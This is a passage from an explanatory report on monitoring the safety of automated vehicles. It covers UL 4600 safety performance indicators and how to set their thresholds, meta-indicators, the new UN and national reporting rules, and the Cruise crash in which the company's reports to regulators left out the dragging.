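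An SPI can test an assumption as well as an outcome. Koopman's (2021) examples include correlated failures of several sensors, intrusions into a buffer zone around pedestrians, time spent too close to the vehicle ahead, and defects found in maintenance. BMW's estimate for braking in traffic jams, described earlier, assumed that three sensors fail independently. If they do, two or more should miss the same pedestrian about 11 times in a million encounters. A count of 40 would refute the assumption even if no car had hit anyone.

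Unlike a runtime monitor, an SPI need not trigger a response in an individual car. A violation may show up only in a month of data from the whole fleet.

The narrower definition has a drawback because Koopman and Kane treat anything outside the safety case as unrelated to safety by definition. If a maker never made a claim about delays to fire engines, it would have no SPI for them, and San Francisco's 74 incident reports would not have counted as violations.

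### Why lagging indicators are not enough

Lagging indicators count harm already done, such as collisions per million miles. Leading indicators count precursors to harm, such as near misses or unexpected activations of a fail-safe. A note in UL 4600 (16.2.2.6.2) says that relying on lagging indicators alone is not acceptable. The obvious reason is that they can't reveal a problem until somebody has been hurt.

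The other reason is statistical. Perren, Reed and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance*, a report for the British Department for Transport, start from 4.84 deaths per billion vehicle miles on Britain's urban roads. A fleet would have to drive more than 600 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that automated vehicles do no worse. They calculate that 100 shuttles running day and night at 20 mph would need about 35 years. A fleet of 3,000 robotaxis, each driving 150 miles a day, would cover that distance in under four years. But its software would have changed many times by then, and miles driven by an old version are weak evidence about a new one.

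Lagging indicators can signal that a fleet is unsafe much sooner than they can show that it is safe, so they are worth having as an alarm. At the British urban rate, a fleet should have about 0.1 deaths in its first 20 million miles, and two deaths in that distance would happen by chance less than once in 200 times. Lagging indicators are also the only check on whether the leading indicators predict anything.

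Perren and colleagues reviewed 15 candidate leading indicators. Some describe how the car moves, such as hard acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). Others describe how close it gets to other road users, the state of its own systems, whether it obeys traffic rules, and how safe people feel around it. For immediate use, they recommended measures of proximity and motion, disengagements (changes from automated to manual control) and traffic violations. They chose these mainly because the data was available and a link with safety was likely. Nobody had yet established how well the indicators predict safety for automated vehicles, so they could not choose on that basis.

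### Chapter 16 and the clauses around it

Chapter 16 of UL 4600 is entirely about metrics and SPIs, and other chapters refer to it. The table follows Ratiu and colleagues' account of the standard and adds a running example, an SPI for losing track of pedestrians.

| Part of UL 4600 | What it calls for | In the pedestrian example |
|---|---|---|
| 16.1.1 | SPIs in the safety case | The claim about tracking pedestrians has an SPI attached |
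| 16.2.1 to 16.2.5 | Definition of the SPIs | Engineers define "nearby" and "lost", and set a threshold |
| 16.3.1 | Collection of violations and metric data | Cars report each lost track and the miles they drove |
| 16.3.2 | Improvement of the item from SPI data | Engineers correct the tracking software |
| 16.3.3 | Use of other data to validate the SPIs and make them predict better | Analysts look for complaints about near misses where no car reported a lost track |
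| 6.5.1.3 | Estimates of the remaining risk from leading metrics, checked against lagging ones | The maker compares predicted with actual collisions |
| 9.1.4.6.3 | A link between SPI data and the configuration it came from | Each report carries the version of the software and sensors |
| 14.6.2.2 | A review of the SPIs as part of the safety analysis of an update | Engineers check whether a new tracker changes what counts as "lost" |

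The entry on risk assessment is a highly recommended prompt, so a maker has some room to argue that it does not apply. The standard also requires SPIs where evidence in the safety case is hard to reproduce. It highly recommends metrics for the maker's safety culture, so the metrics are not limited to the car.

Clause 16.3.3 partly corrects the drawback in the definition. Analysts who look at data that no SPI uses may find a kind of harm that the safety case left out.

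### Setting a threshold

Suppose a safety case allows one collision per 100 million miles caused by the system losing track of a nearby pedestrian. Most lost tracks are harmless, because the pedestrian is not in the car's path or the system finds them again in time. If the maker estimates that 1 lost track in 1,000 ends in a collision, it can claim the risk is acceptable as long as the system loses track at most once per 100,000 miles.

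A fleet that drives 2 million miles in a month should then have at most 20 such events on average. This month it records 32.

Counts of rare events vary by chance. If the events are independent and the true average is 20 a month, the chance of exactly k events in a month is e⁻²⁰ · 20ᵏ / k! (the Poisson distribution). The simplest rule, treating any count above 20 as a violation, would therefore raise a false alarm in 44 per cent of months for a fleet that exactly met the claim. A higher threshold raises fewer false alarms but misses more real problems, as the following probabilities show.

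| Threshold for a violation | True rate as claimed (20 a month) | 50 per cent too high (30 a month) | Twice as high (40 a month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 or more | 44% | 96% | Over 99% |
| 28 or more | 5% | 67% | 98% |
| 32 or more | 0.8% | 38% | 91% |

A maker that wants the chance of a false alarm to stay below 1 per cent a month has to set the threshold at 32, which the month in the example just reaches. At that threshold, as the middle column shows, a fleet that loses pedestrians 50 per cent too often would go undetected in most months. A maker that considers a lost pedestrian more serious than a wasted investigation should prefer 28 and accept a false alarm roughly every 19 months.

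That trade-off gets harder with many SPIs. If a safety case has 300 of them, each with a monthly false-alarm rate of 0.8 per cent, analysts should expect two or three false violations a month. At 5 per cent, they would have about 15 and might start to dismiss them.

The counting period matters too, because if an update made the system lose pedestrians ten times as often, waiting until the end of the month would be reckless. A second threshold of five events in a day would catch that increase on the first day nearly 80 per cent of the time, and would raise a false alarm about once in four years.

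All these figures assume that events are independent. If 12 of the 32 events happened at one street festival, the month had only 21 separate occasions, which is close to what the maker expected. The festival would still deserve attention, but the problem would be tracking in dense crowds more than tracking in general.

Perren and colleagues suggest starting with thresholds chosen by each maker and moving to common ones set by a regulator as data accumulates. A maker can fit thresholds closely to its own ODD and vehicle, but then nobody can compare one company with another. A regulator can set common thresholds for a few reference ODDs, though a small difference between two ODDs may change the risk a great deal. In either case, the regulator has to be willing to reject a threshold. If the maker in the example had claimed only one lost track per 50,000 miles, it would have expected 40 events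 that month, and the 32 it recorded would have seemed better than expected.

### What 32 events refute

The best estimate from the month's data is one lost track per 62,500 miles, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from one per 91,000 to one per 44,000. The claimed rate of one per 100,000 lies outside this interval, which is good reason to reject the claim. This does not mean that the claim has only a 0.8 per cent chance of being true, because that chance also depends on how strong the earlier evidence for it was.

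The car may still be acceptably safe despite the violation. Ratiu and colleagues point out that claims low in the argument can fail fairly often without a loss, because other safety mechanisms and margins stop the failure from spreading. If the estimate of 1 collision in 1,000 lost tracks is right, the expected collision rate has risen from one per 100 million miles to one per 62.5 million. But the argument for acceptable risk has lost one of its premises, so the maker can't carry on as though the argument still held.

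Raising the threshold to 40 would be the easiest way to remove the violation, but it would be legitimate only if the maker had independent grounds, such as new evidence that far fewer than 1 in 1,000 lost tracks end in a collision.

Linking the data to configurations can narrow down the cause. Suppose vehicles running an older software version drove 1.5 million of the miles and had 17 events, while those running a new version drove 0.5 million and had 15. For those mileages, the expected counts were 15 events for the old version and 5 for the new one. Chance would produce 15 or more events with the new version only about once in 4,400 months. Without version numbers in the reports, engineers might spend weeks looking for a change on the streets.

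The comparison with lagging indicators tests the other number in the argument, the 1 in 1,000 chance that a lost track leads to a collision. Over three years at the claimed rate, the fleet would lose track of 720 pedestrians, which should result in about 0.7 collisions. If there were four, the 1 in 1,000 figure would almost certainly be too optimistic, and the maker would have to tighten the limit on lost tracks even if the fleet had always met it.

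How a company reacts to a violation also depends on its attitude to bad news. Koopman argued in his *SEAMS Keynote talk* (2022) that the car industry's presumption that a released vehicle is safe had too often led it to deny or play down evidence of risk to avoid recalls and blame. He wanted companies to treat responding to automatic incident reports as routine work. A culture of blame would be especially damaging for SPIs because the people who might be blamed usually also choose the thresholds.

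### What a quiet month does not prove

An SPI violation refutes the claim, but as Ratiu and colleagues stress, the claim can also be false while its SPI stays within the limit.

To show with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below one per 100,000 miles, the fleet would have to record 12 events or fewer in a month. A count from 13 to 31 would neither refute the claim nor confirm it at that level.

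The cars may also fail to report events. If the fleet reports only half of its lost tracks, a true count of 32 appears as 16, which is below the expected 20. Serious crashes can destroy the recorder, and Perren and colleagues say this may skew the data towards minor crashes. They recommend also using police reports, reports from the public and investigations, because these cover events that a vehicle cannot detect itself.

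Averages hide small groups here, as they did in the test results for a pedestrian detector. If road workers account for 1 per cent of lost tracks, the fleet loses track of one about every five months, and a tenfold increase would add fewer than two lost tracks a month to the total, which nobody would notice. A separate SPI for road workers, with a threshold of three lost tracks a month, would almost never raise a false alarm and would detect the tenfold increase in about a third of months.

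Finally, a rate per mile depends on where the miles are driven. Moving half the fleet to motorways, where pedestrians are rare, would nearly halve the number of lost tracks even if the software did not improve. Perren and colleagues therefore want makers to adjust for exposure to risk and to sort events by the conditions in which they happened. In the example, lost tracks per 10,000 encounters with pedestrians would be a better metric than lost tracks per mile. Sorting events is not always straightforward, because it may be uncertain whether a scene counts as rain or night (*CUBICS*, 2026).

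### Degrees of confidence

In an ordinary safety case, an SPI can only refute a claim or leave it unchanged. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) describes a method in which a good record gradually strengthens a claim. Each claim has values for belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to 1. After r successes and s failures, these are r/(r+s+2), s/(r+s+2) and 2/(r+s+2), so uncertainty shrinks as evidence accumulates.

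They tried this on a learned component that detects traffic cones in simulated construction zones. In tests before use, it had found 2,334 of 2,440 cones, which gives a belief of 0.956 and an uncertainty of less than 0.001. They then added uncertainty by hand to reflect doubts about the dataset's quality. During the simulated drives, the SPI counted a camera frame as a failure if the detector missed at least half the cones within range, and assessed ten frames at a time. Ten good frames give a belief of 0.83 and an uncertainty of 0.17. If three of the ten are bad, belief falls to 0.58 and disbelief rises to 0.25.

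A special rule then updates the claim, raising belief slowly after good frames and immediately shifting some belief to disbelief after a violation. In one drive, belief dropped sharply when some cones probably hid others from the camera, then recovered slowly.

The rule deliberately departs from standard probability theory to react faster to danger, so its numbers are not probabilities that the claim is true. They are more useful for deciding when to investigate, and for showing an auditor afterwards why someone did. The method would also need care with claims that allow some failures. If a claim permits 20 lost pedestrians a month, penalizing each one would reduce confidence in the claim even if it were true, so the penalty should apply only when the monthly count reaches the threshold. The position of every cone is also known in the simulator, whereas on a real road the maker would first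 have to find out what the detector had missed.

### An argument about the indicators themselves

SPIs are useful only if they cover the right claims and somebody acts on them. Ratiu and colleagues, from two Volkswagen companies and two German universities, set out the argument that a maker implicitly relies on when it uses SPIs. The top claim is that the SPIs keep the safety case valid for the whole life of the product. Three claims support it, about coverage, collection and response.

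Coverage requires enough lagging SPIs to capture every incident, loss and near miss of the vehicle as a whole, and leading SPIs that warn the maker early enough to react. A safety case has too many claims for each to have its own SPI, so the maker must also argue that the SPIs cover the important claims.

Collecting field data requires cars to record and transmit violations reliably and engineers to find the root cause of each one in time. Engineers have less time with a larger fleet because it will encounter the same problem again sooner.

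The response to field data can change the safety case and its SPIs, the product, or how the fleet operates. Operational changes range from lowering speeds to closing an area or, at the extreme, taking every car out of service.

Ratiu and colleagues then raise eleven "challenge claims" against their own argument. They propose eight "meta-SPIs" for these claims to indicate whether the SPIs are working.

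| Part of the argument | Challenge | What the meta-SPI detects |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | In an open world, no set of SPIs is good enough | A loss that no lower-level SPI predicted |
| Coverage | SPIs miss violations of their claims, predict too little or leave parts of the safety case uncovered | A violation high in the argument with none below it |
| Collection | Analysis takes too long | The same SPI is violated again before analysis of the last violation is complete |
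| Collection | Engineers cannot find the cause | An investigation that ends without a conclusive cause |
| Collection | Correlations and other data do not help | Violations that continue while the data gives no insight into them |
| Response | The response is too late or does not work | The same SPI is violated again after the response |
| Response | New SPIs are no better than the old ones | High-level violations that keep coming as a surprise |
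| Response | Restrictions on operation are too weak | Further violations while the restrictions are in force |

In the pedestrian example, the first meta-SPI would detect a collision with a pedestrian in a month when the fleet had lost track of only 15 pedestrians and no other SPI had been violated. The car might have tracked the person perfectly but wrongly predicted that she would wait at the kerb. The maker would then need an SPI for wrong predictions, and its product could be unsafe despite excellent tracking.

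Some of the other meta-SPIs would probably have been useful to Waymo. One is meant to detect ineffective responses, such as the problem the DMV complained about, where incursions recurred despite earlier corrections. A maker that tracked this meta-SPI could have restricted its cars before the regulator did.

The meta-SPI for unpredicted losses is unavoidably a lagging indicator, because it can reveal a gap in coverage only after that gap has led to a loss. The second meta-SPI lags less, since a near miss can be a high-level violation, and near misses are far more common than losses. Meta-SPIs also need their own thresholds, which Ratiu and colleagues do not specify. For example, one unexplained violation a year might be normal, while one a week would be alarming. Ratiu and colleagues call their work an initial step and had not yet validated the meta-SPIs in practice.

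### BMW's round-the-clock review

One of the few published accounts of practice comes from BMW. Its system for motorway traffic jams performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, typically a controlled stop, when it cannot continue and the driver does not take over. A stationary car on a motorway is dangerous, so BMW counted frequent manoeuvres as a safety problem in its risk assessment. Werling and colleagues describe a dedicated team that analyses every such manoeuvre in the customer fleet around the clock. If manoeuvres cluster unexpectedly in a region or on a stretch of road, criteria set in advance require BMW to shut the system down there immediately.

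These criteria work like an SPI threshold, and the response to a violation is decided in advance. This saves time and makes it harder to argue for delaying an embarrassing shutdown.

Choosing the criteria is hard because clusters also arise by chance. Suppose a fleet performs 200 manoeuvres a month, spread at random over 1,000 stretches of road. Three in one month would be very unlikely on any particular stretch, but across all 1,000 it should happen about once a month. Four in one month on the same stretch should happen about once every year and a half. If closing a stretch causes little disruption, the maker can reasonably set the threshold at three and accept some unnecessary closures.

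Werling and colleagues report that all the parameters from field monitoring are within expected norms, but they give no numbers of manoeuvres, clusters or shutdowns, and all the evidence comes from the manufacturer. The same approach would be hard to apply to robotaxis. BMW's team can study each event because the system works in narrow conditions and has a driver to fall back on. A team trying to analyse every robotaxi stop in real time during the San Francisco blackout would have fallen far behind.

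### The European Commission's test

Both the pedestrian SPI and BMW's count of manoeuvres rely on the assumption that precursors predict harm. In October 2026, the European Commission presented a test of some leading indicators to the UN working group on automated driving and proposed adding such indicators to the UN rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the test used data from SHRP2, a large American study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving, including 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The area under the curve for distinguishing crashes from normal driving was 0.883 for distance headway (the distance to the vehicle ahead) and 0.832 for time to collision (the time until impact if both vehicles keep their present speed).

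The curve shows how an indicator performs at every threshold. An analyst starts with a strict threshold that flags almost nothing and gradually relaxes it, plotting the share of crashes flagged against the share of normal driving flagged at each step. The area under the curve equals the probability that the indicator rates a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect indicator 1. Distance headway scores about 0.88, which means it rates the crash as more dangerous in about 88 of 100 such pairs.

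The share of crashes that distance headway catches depends on the threshold, so it is not necessarily 88 per cent. If the scores for crashes and for normal driving both follow bell curves of the same width, then at a threshold that flags 5 per cent of normal driving, distance headway would catch about 52 per cent of crashes and time to collision about 39 per cent. The great majority of flags would be false, as with novelty alarms.

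One possible reason plain distance does better than time to collision, which takes speed into account, is tailgating. If two cars drive at 100 km/h with 5 metres between them, they are not getting any closer, so the time to collision is infinite, although the driver behind has less than a fifth of a second to react if the first car hits something. Another possible reason is that the conventional time to collision covers only one vehicle following another along a line, as *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) explains. For crossings, turns and lane changes, analysts need a two-dimensional version, which predicts the area each road user will occupy and finds the earliest time at which the areas overlap. Pedestrians mostly cross in front of cars, so the conventional version would be a poor choice for a robotaxi's most important SPIs.

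The scores are respectable, but they measure performance on an easier task than the one a safety case depends on. The distance to the vehicle ahead is necessarily short just before a rear-end crash, so an indicator measured at that moment partly describes the crash instead of predicting it. An SPI has to support the claim that more close encounters across a whole fleet this month mean more crashes later. An indicator that identifies individual crashes well might still rise for harmless reasons, such as the fleet starting to drive in heavier traffic.

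*From Lagging to Leading* (2026) takes up a question closer to this one, whether hard braking indicates crash risk on a stretch of road. It calls the link between driving risk and crash risk a key issue for all events short of a crash. Even a strong link between hard braking and crashes would only show which roads are dangerous for human drivers, and a maker would still have to find out whether its own cars have trouble in the same places.

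### From human drivers to automated ones

Some of what researchers know about human driving should apply to any vehicle. Driving close to another car at high speed leaves little margin for error, and running a red light is dangerous, whether a person or a computer is driving. Perren and colleagues expect proximity, acceleration and traffic violations to be useful for automated vehicles largely because they correlate with safety in human drivers.

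Other links depend on how people drive. A person who brakes hard has seen the danger, but a robotaxi that fails to detect a pedestrian does not brake at all, so an indicator based on hard braking could look best when perception is worst. Conversely, an automated system that reacts faster than a person may be safe at a following distance that would be reckless for a human driver. Makers can also tune their software to an indicator. For example, a car that always brakes gently will score very well on hard braking but may take longer to stop.

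Data from human driving also contains few of the dangerous situations that people avoid without thinking. Koopman, Kane and Black called this the human filter pitfall in 2019. They gave the hypothetical example of an automatic emergency brake that works badly when there is an obstacle in a tight bend. If drivers habitually slow down for such bends, years of field data will show no problem. An automated car that takes the bend as fast as its tyres allow would then expose the weakness. An indicator validated on human crashes could similarly miss mistakes that only automated cars make, because it has never been tested on them. None of the proximity measures, for instance, would have warned of robotaxis blocking fire engines, since a stopped car can obstruct a street without coming close to hitting anyone.

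Perren and colleagues suggest checking each indicator against what happened after each trigger. In their example, 10 per cent of triggers are collisions, 60 per cent are clear near misses and 30 per cent are false alarms. They conclude that the indicator is seven times as useful as counting collisions alone. That figure is too high because it counts every near miss as equal to a collision, and people decide what was a near miss. It shows that the indicator finds situations that look dangerous to an analyst, but not that reducing their number would prevent collisions.

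A stronger test would be to fix an indicator in advance, use it to predict the number of minor collisions for each software version or city, and compare the predictions with the results. Suppose a fleet has ten minor collisions in a typical month, and the indicator predicts that a new version will have twice as many. Six months is easily enough to tell 60 collisions from 120. Deaths are too rare for this test. At the British urban rate, a fleet driving 2 million miles a month would average one death in almost nine years. The maker would therefore have to assume that an indicator that predicts minor collisions also predicts fatal ones, which is doubtful if most of the minor ones are scrapes in car parks.

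## What regulators require makers to monitor and report

A maker that follows UL 4600 uses indicators to check whether its safety claims still hold, but it doesn't have to share the results with anyone outside the company. Regulators have made parts of this voluntary arrangement a legal duty. Under what they call in-service monitoring and reporting, the maker must collect safety data after release and send specified parts of it to an authority.

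Reporting became a legal requirement before monitoring did. In June 2021, NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes of automated vehicles in the United States, but did not tell them how to monitor their fleets. In August 2022, the EU's regulation on fully automated vehicles covered both monitoring and reporting. In June 2026, the United Nations adopted two texts that extend the same approach well beyond Europe.

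### Two UN texts for two legal systems

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) adopted UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 on 24 June 2026. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) explains that there are two texts because countries regulate cars in two ways. In the EU, Japan and South Korea, an authority must approve each vehicle type before anyone may sell it. Regulation 185 is for these countries, which will accept each other's approvals. The United States, Canada and China belong to a separate agreement, under which Global Technical Regulation 26 is a template. Each country decides whether and how to write it into its own law.

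Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the contracting parties on 30 July, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. It would then take effect at the end of January 2027. That many objections would be surprising, since the EU, Japan and the UK helped write the text.

The official guidance on applying the rules will probably come after the rules take effect. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as its possible adoption date, so authorities may have to work from a draft for the first two months.

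In January 2026, NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) outlined the draft, which covered driving performance, the interaction between the system and its users, the maker's safety management, the test environment, the safety case and monitoring after deployment. The adopted texts kept all of these. The last changes to Regulation 185, between April and June, were mostly editorial, although GlobalAutoRegs (2026) notes that they also affected the rules on fallback and data recording.

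Japan's representative told WP.29 that the rules in both texts rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). This makes sense if many hazards are too rare for any test to find, but it means the rules protect the public only as well as the monitoring works.

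### Auditing the company and assessing the argument

A safety management system is the set of processes a company uses to manage safety, from development until the last vehicle is taken out of service. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes periodic independent audits of this system, both internal and external. The duties also apply to suppliers, software developers and service providers.

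The audit checks the maker's processes, while the assessment of the safety case checks its argument that the product is safe enough. Suppose again that a maker counts how often its robotaxis lose track of a nearby pedestrian. An auditor would check that someone receives the monthly count, that a threshold exists, and that someone has the authority to stop the fleet. An assessor would ask whether one lost track per 100,000 miles supports the claim that the cars are safe enough. A well-run company can pass the audit even if its safety argument is weak, and a good argument can become outdated if nobody audits the company.

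The safety case has to show that the ADS is free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Neither text defines that standard numerically. A British proposal for the guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would have the maker explain how it applies the concept, either by modelling a reference driver or by looking at particular behaviours. The maker therefore still helps choose the benchmark, as it does under UL 4600, but an approval authority can now reject it. Authorities can also judge whether the maker's simulations are credible and ask for further tests.

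Every vehicle needs a data storage system for automated driving, which records safety-related events in a standard format and lets authorities retrieve the records. Sandhu and colleagues also report that the framework assumes the ADS will not change its driving behaviour by learning inside the vehicle. Under that assumption, vehicles on the road run the software that was assessed, and a lesson from one car reaches the others only through an update from the maker.

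### Critical occurrences and reporting deadlines

The UN texts call a safety-relevant event an occurrence and sort occurrences by severity. The draft set out three levels of reporting, according to the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026): timely notification of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical ones, and periodic reports on broader trends. Under the adopted version, according to Sandhu and colleagues, makers must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety-performance data every year.

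Besides crashes, reportable events include operation outside the ODD, cybersecurity incidents, emergency manoeuvres, unauthorised modifications and maintenance problems. One example of a maintenance problem, from a proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, is a workshop that does not follow the manufacturer's repair instructions.

The definition of a "critical occurrence" is less clear than it should be. The draft's criteria included an injury that needs "medical attention" and a vehicle that has to be towed away. The adopted text also has a criterion based on delta-V, the change in a vehicle's speed during an impact. In October 2026, the UK submitted a list of drafting faults to the UN working group on automated driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the definition uses logically inconsistent language, the reporting templates lack some rows,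 and two templates divide a vehicle's damage areas differently. If two makers read the definition differently, the counts they report will not be comparable.

An exit from the ODD is harder to report because somebody has to notice it first. The Waymo cars that drove into a closed section of Highway 101 had failed to recognise the closure, so they are unlikely to have logged it as an exit. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, a status note on the guidance, lists examples and metrics for operation outside the ODD as work still to be done.

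The fleet in the earlier example lost track of 32 pedestrians in a month, when its safety case allowed for 20. If a car braked hard to avoid somebody in six of those cases, the maker would probably have to report those six as emergency manoeuvres. It would probably not have to report the other 26 individually, because they did no harm and led to no manoeuvre. The six reports alone would not show that the safety case's claim was false. An authority might first see the pattern in the annual data, if the maker presents the data in a way that shows it.

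The deadlines are also long when measured in miles. A fleet of 3,000 robotaxis, each driving 150 miles a day, covers 13.5 million miles in 30 days. If a fault shows up once in a million miles, the fleet can be expected to encounter it another 13 or 14 times before the follow-up report is due. So the maker's own monitoring has to be much faster than its reporting. The report lets somebody else check whether the maker reacted.

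### The duty to keep improving

The safety management system must include processes for continuous improvement, which the draft guidance covers under paragraph 7.1.8.2 of Regulation 185. In May 2026, the European Commission and its research centre proposed wording for that guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, under the proposed wording makers systematically analyse every occurrence, but an analysis need not lead to corrective action. A maker may close an occurrence without making every correction it has identified. It decides what to address, and how, based on an overall assessment of the consequences and the effect of making a change.

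It makes sense to give companies latitude over whether to correct a finding, because any change to a learned component can make something else worse. For example, retraining can improve the overall detection rate but lower the rate for road workers. A rule that required a fix for every anomaly would lead to hasty updates. But the same latitude would let a company close an inconvenient finding by deciding that a correction isn't worth making. An auditor can catch this only by reading closed cases as well as open ones, and by checking whether the reasons given at the time still look right after later events.

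### How the European, American and Chinese rules compare

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) introduced many of these ideas four years before the UN texts. It applies to fully automated vehicles, at first only those built in small series. The Commission amended it on 3 March 2026 through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). Sandhu and colleagues expect the EU to add Regulation 185 to its approval system shortly.

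Under the 2022 text, the annual report must list events and show that the field record is not inconsistent with the safety performance assessed before the vehicle went on sale. The maker must also demonstrate that it has dealt adequately with any significant problem it has discovered since. Of all these rules, this one comes closest to working like a safety performance indicator, because it compares what happened on the road with what the maker had argued. It sets no thresholds, so the maker has considerable room to decide what counts as an inconsistency.

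The American rule is narrower and more specific. NHTSA's Standing General Order applies only to companies the agency has named and served. They must report a crash if the automated driving system was engaged at the time or within the 30 seconds before. The order also covers Level 2 driver assistance, in which a person still supervises the car. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the version in force since the agency revised the order in 2025.

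| Rules | Who reports what | To whom | How fast | Do near misses count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 (voluntary) | Vehicles and services report violations of safety performance indicators | The maker | Soon enough to keep the safety case valid | Yes, lagging indicators alone are not enough |
| UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 | The maker reports critical events, other listed occurrences and yearly safety data | The approval authority or its national equivalent | Promptly, within 30 days, and yearly | Partly, as emergency manoeuvres |
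| EU Regulation 2022/1426 (2022 text) | The maker reports critical occurrences, problems it has to remedy, and a yearly record | Approval authority; for urgent reports also market surveillance authorities and the Commission | Without delay, within one month, and yearly | Partly, as manoeuvres to prevent a collision |
| US order, serious crashes | Named makers and operators report deaths, hospital transport, airbag deployment and any strike of a vulnerable road user; for an ADS, also tow-aways | NHTSA | Within five days of notice | No |
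| US order, lesser ADS crashes | The same companies report other crashes with property damage that meet set criteria | NHTSA | By the 15th of the following month | No |

Under the American definitions, a company has "notice" of a crash as soon as it hears of one from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, whether or not it has verified the facts. This leaves little room to delay reporting. A vehicle also counts as involved in a crash if its steering or braking allegedly contributed to someone else's collision, even if the vehicle itself touched nothing.

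An incident must still involve a physical impact to be reportable. The 1,593 stops in the San Francisco blackout were not reportable in themselves, and neither is a robotaxi that holds up an ambulance without hitting anything. The 2025 revision also dropped the requirement to report some minor crashes. If another car runs into a stationary robotaxi and does $800 of damage, the operator no longer has to report it, provided that none of the serious criteria apply. NHTSA accepts that automated driving can contribute to such crashes, for instance when a car stops in an unexpected place, but it has found from thousands of reports that "fender benders" seldom lead to anything it can act on.

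Commenters asked NHTSA to collect reports of near misses as well as crashes, but it declined because of the burden on companies. The agency estimates that current reporting takes all the companies together 19,208 hours a year, roughly the working time of ten full-time employees. Near misses are far more common than crashes, so reporting each one could multiply that figure many times. A monthly count of near misses by software version would take much less work and be more useful to an analyst than separate narratives.

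China has gone straight to a mandatory product standard, GB 44721:2026, which appeared on 30 July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to cars, buses and trucks with Level 3 systems, which need a person ready to take over, or Level 4 systems, which need no human supervision. New vehicle types must comply from 1 July 2027 and all types from 1 July 2028. SESEC's *China Unveils Mandatory ADS Safety Standards, Aligning with UN Global Tech Regulation* (2026) connects China's drafts with the UN text, whose development China helped to lead. China's representative told the UN's working party on automated vehicles in January 2026 that the national rules build on the draft UN text and add more detailed provisions. A maker that prepares for the UN rules will therefore have done much, but not all, of the work needed to comply in China.

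### The Cruise crash and the missing 20 feet

The dragging case described earlier happened in San Francisco on the evening of 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a woman crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The robotaxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and followed the usual procedure of pulling over. The car dragged the woman underneath it for about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries.

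Cruise knew about the dragging within hours. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise and GM hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees were aware of it before the company met officials on 3 October. In several of those meetings, Cruise tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and relied on it to show the dragging, which nobody from the company mentioned. California's DMV says the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped.

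Cruise's written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. NHTSA's order at the time required a report within one day of a serious crash and an update after ten days, and Cruise submitted both. The DMV heard about the second movement from another agency and received the full video on 13 October.

Cruise left out the part of the crash that engineers and regulators most needed to know about. Up to the robotaxi's first stop, the human driver appears to be at fault, because the robotaxi braked hard and could not avoid the collision. The robotaxi then set off again and travelled 20 feet without having located the person it had hit, which was a separate fault. Every car in the fleet ran the same software, but a regulator that read only about the first part would have had little reason to restrict any of them.

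The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Two days later the company halted its driverless service across the country, and it then recalled 950 cars. Cruise later paid $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA. In November 2024, it admitted to the Justice Department that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and it agreed to pay $500,000. The penalties totaled about $2.1 million, a small sum compared with the billions GM had put into the business. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more, and GM stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024.

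Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials, which is close to the culture of denial Koopman had warned about. It did not find that employees had set out to deceive regulators. The reports arrived on time and the crash easily met the reporting criteria, so neither shorter deadlines nor wider criteria would have helped. An authority that receives only a company's summary depends on the company to include unfavourable facts.

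The data recorder in the UN rules could give an authority a second source to compare with the written report. But the UK has raised open questions about what makers must record and report once a car has come to its safe stop, and in the Cruise case the dragging began after a stop. Criminal liability is another protection against incomplete or false reports. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects Britain to combine the UN rules with its own Automated Vehicles Act 2024. That Act makes it an offence for a company to withhold safety information from the regulator or give it false information, with heavier penalties if somebody is killed or seriously injured.

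### Burden, confidentiality and independence

In its February 2026 reply to NHTSA's request for comments, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), whose members make most of the cars sold in the United States, supported adopting the draft UN text but objected to much of the detail. It argued that the threshold for reporting injuries is too low, because "medical attention" might include buying a bandage at a pharmacy. It also argued that a tow-away is a poor indicator of severity, because a slight knock to a sensor can leave an automated car unable to drive. Finally, it feared that makers would have to send NHTSA the same facts through several systems.

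It recommends the thresholds of the American order instead. These would exclude injuries that need only a bandage, because the order counts only people taken to hospital. They would still cover a minor crash that disables a sensor if the vehicle is towed, since the order makes every tow-away of an ADS vehicle reportable within five days. Such a crash may be worth reporting, because it shows that the car hit something, or was hit, in a way the maker may not have expected.

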